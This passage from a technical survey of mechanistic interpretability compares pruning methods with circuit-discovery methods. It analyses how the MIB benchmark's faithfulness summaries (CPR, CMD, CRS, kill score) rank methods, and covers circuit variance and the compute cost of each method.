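#### Sharing out sparsity

EvoPress can also decide what share of the weights each part of the model should lose, leaving SparseGPT to choose the individual weights. The alternatives are to remove the same share everywhere or to use OWL, which scores layers by their unusually large activations. These are average benchmark scores for Llama 3 8B, which reaches 68.6% intact:

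| Weights removed | Same share | OWL | EvoPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| 60% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 44.1% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

The search took a few hours on one consumer GPU, and a lighter version took a little over one hour. At 50% sparsity, where the pruned model is still useful, the search gained less than a point.

A comparison with BESA shows the value of looking beyond a single layer. BESA uses gradient descent to decide how many weights to remove from each matrix within a transformer layer, but it removes the same total from every layer. With 70% of Llama 2 7B's weights removed, BESA lowered perplexity on C4 from 97.5 to 67.6 in 16 minutes, excluding tuning time. EvoPress, which could remove more weights from some layers than others, reached 19.5 in two hours.

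Sieberling and colleagues also tried an exact method on a related problem, reducing the number of bits used to store each layer's weights. They used dynamic programming to find the assignment of bits with the lowest summed layer error. On all three models they tested, this assignment gave worse perplexity on the WikiText-2 dataset than giving every layer three bits. For Llama 3 8B, the perplexity was 29.0, compared with 12.2 for equal bits and 7.5 for EvoPress, although the benchmark score was slightly higher than with equal bits.

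### What carries over to circuits

In these experiments, joint selection helps most when little of the network remains. Circuits often keep only a few percent of a model's edges, but this doesn't show that they need joint selection even more, because the percentages aren't comparable. A pruned language model has to predict every kind of text, so nearly every layer does something useful. Most components may do nothing for the one narrow behaviour a circuit explains, and removing those components creates no interactions, however many there are.

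Unlike a circuit search, pruning can also change the remaining weights. This let Optimal Brain Surgeon find the cancelling pair greedily, and on MobileNet it made up for a poor selection. Because a circuit search can't correct its mistakes this way, the same mistakes could do more harm. The closest parallels are therefore the tests that left the remaining weights unchanged, such as Yu and colleagues' selection-only results and the removal of layers from Llama 2. Even these tests delete parts outright, whereas circuit researchers usually patch them.

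Pruning is also successful if it produces any small network that performs the task. Retraining can give the network a new way to do the task, which is fine if the goal is a model that needs less compute, but the result doesn't explain how the original model worked. Circuit methods that borrow pruning techniques, such as Edge Pruning, therefore keep the model's weights frozen.

### Pruning heads before patching them

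*APP* (Accelerated Path Patching; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses pruning as a first filter for circuit discovery. Path patching, the method used to find the IOI circuit, has to test many pairs of senders and receivers, whereas computing pruning scores takes only a few runs of the model.

The team started from FLAP, a pruning method that scores attention heads by their weights and activations. It tended to discard heads that are active only on particular inputs, such as induction heads. They therefore added a contrastive version, which scores each weight by

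$$|W_{ij}|\;\lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}} \rVert_2,$$

where *X* is the input to that weight. A head that behaves identically on both prompts gets a low score.

Neither version of FLAP could replace path patching. To match a five-head circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" in GPT-2 small, FLAP needed 87 heads and the contrastive version needed 38. APP runs both versions, stops each one just before a sharp drop in performance, and combines the heads they keep. It then runs an automated form of path patching on those heads. The pruning step removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure took 60% to 93% less time than path patching on the full model.

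The table compares some of the resulting circuits. Performance is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit keeps, and the last column gives the share of the heads found by path patching that APP also found.

| Model and task | Path patching | APP | Heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 21 heads, 97% | 19 heads, 82% | 86% |
| GPT-2 large, IOI | 193 heads, 93% | 92 heads, 68% | 48% |
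| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B), IOI | 62 heads, 76% | 36 heads, 76% | 56% |
| GPT-2 large, "he" or "she" | 73 heads, 74% | 23 heads, 80% | 34% |

On IOI in GPT-2 large, the filter accounted for most of the missed heads. The combined set contained only 53% of the heads that path patching had found, and the second stage can't restore heads that the first removed. A low recovery rate isn't always a failure, though. In the last two rows, APP's circuits were much smaller than path patching's and performed at least as well, so the circuits that Andersen and colleagues treat as the reference were far from minimal.

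This filter might keep two fully redundant heads, because its contrastive score measures how much a head's activity changes between the prompts, whether or not the change affects the answer. The gradient filter that Gu and colleagues placed before Edge Pruning can miss such heads. However, the path patching that follows the contrastive filter tests heads one at a time, so it may discard both.

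## What benchmarks show about circuit quality and computing cost

A reference circuit can be a poor standard for judging a search, as APP's smaller circuits showed. MIB measures faithfulness instead, so researchers can compare very different methods on the same models and prompts. However, the ranking depends on how they summarise the results.

### MIB's circuit track

The circuit track covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1. The tasks are IOI, MCQA, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, and the easy and challenging versions of the ARC science questions. The benchmark keeps only the 12 model-task pairs in which the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

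Entrants must upload either nine circuits, which keep 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the edges, or one list of edge scores, from which the benchmark takes the top edges at each size. The tenth size is the full model, whose faithfulness is always 1.

One test set is hidden from entrants. For IOI, it uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data, so a circuit that works only for particular names should do badly. Arad and colleagues report that the hidden set has 1,000 prompts for IOI but only 50 for MCQA, so small differences on MCQA may be due to chance.

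Arora and colleagues reported the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution as the leader in September 2026. Its average CPR is nearly four times that of EAP-IG in the 2025 shared task.

### Errors in scoring and errors in selection

The shared task's results for IOI in GPT-2 small help to separate errors in scoring from errors in selection. These are CPR scores on the hidden test set:

| Edge scores | Selection | CPR |
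|---|---|---|
| EAP | Top edges | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG | Top edges | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG | Integer program, bootstrapping and ratio | 1.89 |
| Average of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG | Top edges | 2.11 |
| Exact edge patching | Top edges | 2.30 |

With the selection rule fixed, replacing EAP's estimates with exact effects raises CPR by 1.10. EAP-IG achieves 0.65 of that gain using only gradients. Improving the selection while keeping the EAP-IG scores adds only 0.04, so on this task scoring errors lower CPR far more than selection errors do.

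The averaged scores come from an entry by Mondorf and colleagues. Their average did better than any of the three rankings it combines, as one would expect if the rankings' errors partly cancel. When they also averaged in a mask trained with Edge Pruning, CPR rose to 2.43, slightly above exact patching.

The pattern is weaker in Qwen-2.5. Exact patching scored 1.21 on IOI, below EAP-IG's 1.63, perhaps because it used fewer examples. Averaging the three gradient scores helped on IOI but lowered CPR on MCQA from EAP-IG's 1.16 to 0.79.

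Exact patching also falls far short of the highest CPR a circuit can reach. On IOI validation prompts in GPT-2 small, the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution scored 10.59. Training on whole circuits can exploit interactions that exact patching ignores. However, a score this high shows that the circuits no longer behave like the model.

### How overshoot reverses a verdict

Circuits that match the full model at every size have a CPR of 1. The full model contributes 0.25 to every method's CPR, so a score of 10.59 means that the smaller circuits had an average faithfulness of nearly 14. On average, they raised the logit difference above the fully patched model's by about 14 times as much as the full model does.

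CMD can't be low for such circuits, because

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk \;\ge\; \left|\int_0^1 \bigl(1-f(C_k)\bigr)\,dk\right| = |1-\mathrm{CPR}|.$$

A CPR of 2.30 therefore implies a CMD of at least 1.30 when both are measured on the same circuits. Yet the leaderboard results that Brunello and colleagues reproduce give exact patching a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02 on the same task. The two figures must describe different circuits, because MIB selects circuits by signed scores for CPR and by the magnitudes of the scores for CMD.

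Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released for the 12 model-task pairs. The circuits consisted of attention heads, MLP blocks and the input. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. Summed over the 12 pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, where perfect copies of the model would total 12.

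This reversal is stronger evidence about training objectives than about search. Matryoshka Attribution's standard objective rewards overshoot. JuntaLearner's result comes from a single run with untuned settings, but a gap of 8.1 is unlikely to depend on the random seed.

The score to use depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know why GPT-2 small is less confident than it could be needs a circuit that includes the negative name mover heads, and a high CPR suggests that the circuit leaves such heads out.

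### Why small circuits barely count

CPR and CMD both average over circuit size on a linear scale, but the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic one. Joining the points with straight lines gives each size a weight proportional to the gap around it:

| Share of edges kept | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% (four sizes) | 1.4% | 38% |
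| 2% to 10% (three sizes) | 13.5% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% | 12% |
| 100% | 25% | 5% |

A method can score well on CPR and CMD yet fail at the small circuit sizes where researchers hope to find an explanation. Suppose its circuits recover none of the model's performance with 5% of the edges or fewer, and all of it from 10% onward. Its CPR is then 0.93 and its CMD 0.07. The hand-found IOI circuit has only about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges, and the circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B kept about 0.03% of the edges, which is below the smallest size MIB measures.

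Compactness addresses both this problem and overshoot. If *A*(*k*) is the share of prompts on which the circuit of size *k* prefers the right answer, then

$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i)\,\frac{A(k_i)+A(k_{i+1})}{2}.$$

Overshoot can't raise *A* above 1, but compactness doesn't measure partial success. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 3.5 and the fully patched model's is −3.5, the preferred answer changes at a faithfulness of 0.5. Raising faithfulness from 0.1 to 0.4 then leaves compactness unchanged, even though the circuit has recovered much more of the behaviour.

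The circuit recognition score (CRS), which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced, keeps the partial effects. For any curve *h*, such as faithfulness, measured at sizes ℓ₁ to ℓ_J,

$$\mathrm{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where *w*ⱼ is the spacing around each size on a logarithmic scale. At MIB's ten sizes, the weights are close to those in the last column of the table. The cap means that overshoot neither raises nor lowers the score, so a circuit that produces ten times the model's effect gets full marks. CRS shows how early a circuit recovers the behaviour, but CMD is still needed to show whether it behaves like the model.

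Two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3 show how much the weighting matters. One ranking recovers the behaviour starting with the smallest circuits, while the other recovers nothing until about 1% of the components are kept, and then overshoots.

| Summary | Recovers early | Recovers late |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

On the 12 MIB pairs, Matryoshka Attribution scores better than JuntaLearner on CRS for faithfulness because its average curve rises earlier. CPR ranks the two methods in the same order, but CMD does not. In the Qwen3 example, CPR and CMD give the same ranking and CRS gives a different one. Researchers therefore cannot safely report only one summary.

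### Removing a circuit tests the rest of the model

All these summaries of faithfulness patch everything outside the circuit. The kill score patches the circuit instead and measures the damage as a share of the damage from patching every component:

$$\mathrm{Kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N\setminus C)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)} = 1 - f(N\setminus C).$$

The second expression follows from the definition of faithfulness. Removing a circuit therefore measures how well the rest of the model performs, while keeping only the circuit measures how well it performs alone. The two results are equal only if the circuit and the rest of the model don't interact.

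The knockouts in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* give the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small a faithfulness of 0.61 (2.24/3.68) and a kill score of 1.29 (4.75/3.68). The circuit alone accounts for about three fifths of the behaviour, but removing it lowers the score by more than the full model's total, because the other heads then favour the wrong name. If those heads had been backups for the circuit, the kill score would have been lower than the faithfulness.

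A high kill score can also come from components that every task needs. On IOI in GPT-2 small, patching only the first MLP block eliminates the behaviour, but it also disables the other tasks. The net score subtracts the damage to other tasks, so it is lower for such circuits. In Qwen3, signed EAP-IG rankings matched the best methods on the kill score for four of five tasks, but their net score was negative on three. The same heads often ranked highest for different tasks, with an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching. Faithfulness would not reveal this, because a circuit that has to work alone also needs the components that support every task.

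### Models with known circuits

A benchmark could avoid arguments about metrics by using models whose circuits are known in advance. Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, can produce such models. The program specifies which components do what, so researchers can check a proposed circuit directly against it.

However, the compiled models are unusually easy to search. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each component's interaction with its bypass in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a collection of models for testing circuit discovery. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

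Because Tracr keeps its variables separate, an interaction can appear only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the prompts. Suppose an operation outputs 1 if one count is larger than another. The counts are 3 and 1 on the clean prompt and 1 and 3 on the corrupted one:

| First count | Second count | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (clean) | 1 (clean) | 1 |
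| 1 (corrupted) | 1 (clean) | 0 |
| 3 (clean) | 3 (corrupted) | 0 |
| 1 (corrupted) | 3 (corrupted) | 0 |

Corrupting the first count in the clean run removes the output, but restoring it in the corrupted run doesn't bring the output back. The interaction is 1, as in an AND gate. Most of the compiled programs have no such interaction, so noising and denoising agree, and ranking components one at a time works well. Success on those programs shows that a method can handle the easy case, where components don't interact this way.

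MIB also includes a test on InterpBench, where higher scores mean better recovery of the known circuit. EAP scored 0.73, the usual version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, and a random ranking scored 0.44. The difference between EAP and EAP-IG is too small to show that EAP is better at recovering known circuits. On the real tasks, EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in every column of the shared task's results, a large advantage that does not appear on InterpBench. A harder test would need models with built-in redundancy, like the gates that Chen and colleagues constructed, but at a more realistic size.

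### How much circuits vary between runs

A leaderboard reports one score for each method and task, but a different sample of prompts could give a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats every circuit as an estimate that depends on the sampled inputs, perturbations and selection settings as well as the model. It also notes that researchers seldom report uncertainty or test whether their circuits are stable.

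Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace three kinds of variation to different causes.

#### New samples of the same prompts

The first kind appears when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues attribute part of it to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *K* steps, let *a*ₖ be an activation after *k* steps and *g*ₖ the gradient there. EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that happens in that step:

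$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Consider two edges whose activations both rise by 1 over two steps:

| | Rise and gradient, step 1 | Rise and gradient, step 2 | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge X | 0.9, gradient 1 | 0.1, gradient 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Edge Y | 0.5, gradient 0.6 | 0.5, gradient 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

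If the two effects add up in the output, patching X changes it by 0.9 and patching Y changes it by 0.6. CEAP ranks them correctly and EAP-IG doesn't. Wu and colleagues prove that the exact form of CEAP's score ranks branches in the same order as patching whenever the output is a sum of separate branches. The proof doesn't cover interactions between branches.

To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit for each set, and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits. They repeated this for three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were about equally faithful. More stable scores don't necessarily give better circuits, though. In tests by Arora and colleagues on circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the two kinds of score mostly agreed, and their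 average CPRs were 0.83 and 0.82.

Results from trained methods also vary with the random seed. Matryoshka Attribution's CPR differed by only a few hundredths on most pairs, but on the unstable ARC pair in Llama 3.1, its main run scored 2.99 and the average over three seeds was 2.50.

#### New phrasings

Rephrasing the prompts can change the circuit much more. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with many shared edges within each group and almost none between groups. Circuits also differed by template in other tasks and in another small model.

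A better search can't remove this variation, because the model uses different components for different phrasings. Averaging scores over templates merges several mechanisms into one circuit, much as Rai and colleagues found when they mixed two tasks. The variation also limits what MIB's hidden IOI test can show, because new names and objects change a prompt less than new sentence structures do. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can have endless templates. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which doesn't rule out that a modest number of circuits could cover most phrasings.

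#### Individual prompts

Faithfulness also varies greatly between prompts. On one agreement prompt, the distance |1 − *f*| was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for a larger one. The large distance comes mostly from dividing by a number close to zero. For example, if changing the prompt shifts the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the two shifts differ by only 0.20, but the distance is 20.

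Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores generally came from prompts on which the full model's response was very small. If a benchmark computes a ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios, a few such prompts can dominate the result. Averaging the model's and the circuit's outputs over prompts before dividing can reduce this problem.

### What each method costs

MIB doesn't measure computing cost, and Arad and colleagues note that methods with similar scores could have very different running times. The number of times each method runs the model gives a rough comparison of the computation required. Let *N* be the number of prompt pairs, *E* the number of edges, *H* the number of heads, *m* the number of gradient steps and *T* the number of training steps. The last column assumes GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompt pairs.

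| Method | Model runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | *EN* forward passes, testing edges in sequence | 32 million |
| Exact edge patching | *EN* forward passes, in any order | 32 million |
| Exact head patching | *HN* forward passes | 144,000 |
| EAP-IG | About *mN* forward and backward passes | 5,000 with five steps |
| Integer program | As for EAP-IG, then one optimisation over *E* edge variables for each circuit size | 5,000, plus the solver |
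| Path search (IPE) | A partial run for every extension of every path kept; can grow exponentially with depth | Depends on the threshold |
| Matryoshka Attribution, edges | *T* forward and backward passes, one prompt pair each | 5,000 in the standard setting |
| JuntaLearner, heads | *TBP* forward and backward passes, for *B* sets and *P* prompt pairs per step | Depends on the settings |

A backward pass takes only a few times as much compute as a forward pass, which hardly matters compared with differences this large. For the gradient and mask-learning methods, the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges, *E*. Each pass still takes longer in a larger model, and the memory for edge scores grows with *E*.

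Mask learning can use as little compute as a gradient ranking. In the standard setting, the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution uses as many backward passes as five-step EAP-IG on 1,000 prompt pairs. For heads and MLP blocks, Matryoshka Attribution needs only 500 backward passes, while integrated gradients with 30 steps needs between 3,000 and 30,000. Arora and colleagues estimate that older mask-learning methods need about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution to cover all the circuit sizes.

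Joint training can be faster than exact patching when a model has many heads. On the slowest task for Llama 3.1, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching of single heads took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching, because patching their 144 and 448 heads takes only seconds to minutes.

The advantage on Llama 3.1 holds only if the settings are already known. At about 15 minutes a run, trying seven settings takes longer than patching every head exactly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried 24 to 44 settings for each task on that model, so tuning JuntaLearner took several times as long as computing the exact ranking that the tuned version narrowly beat.
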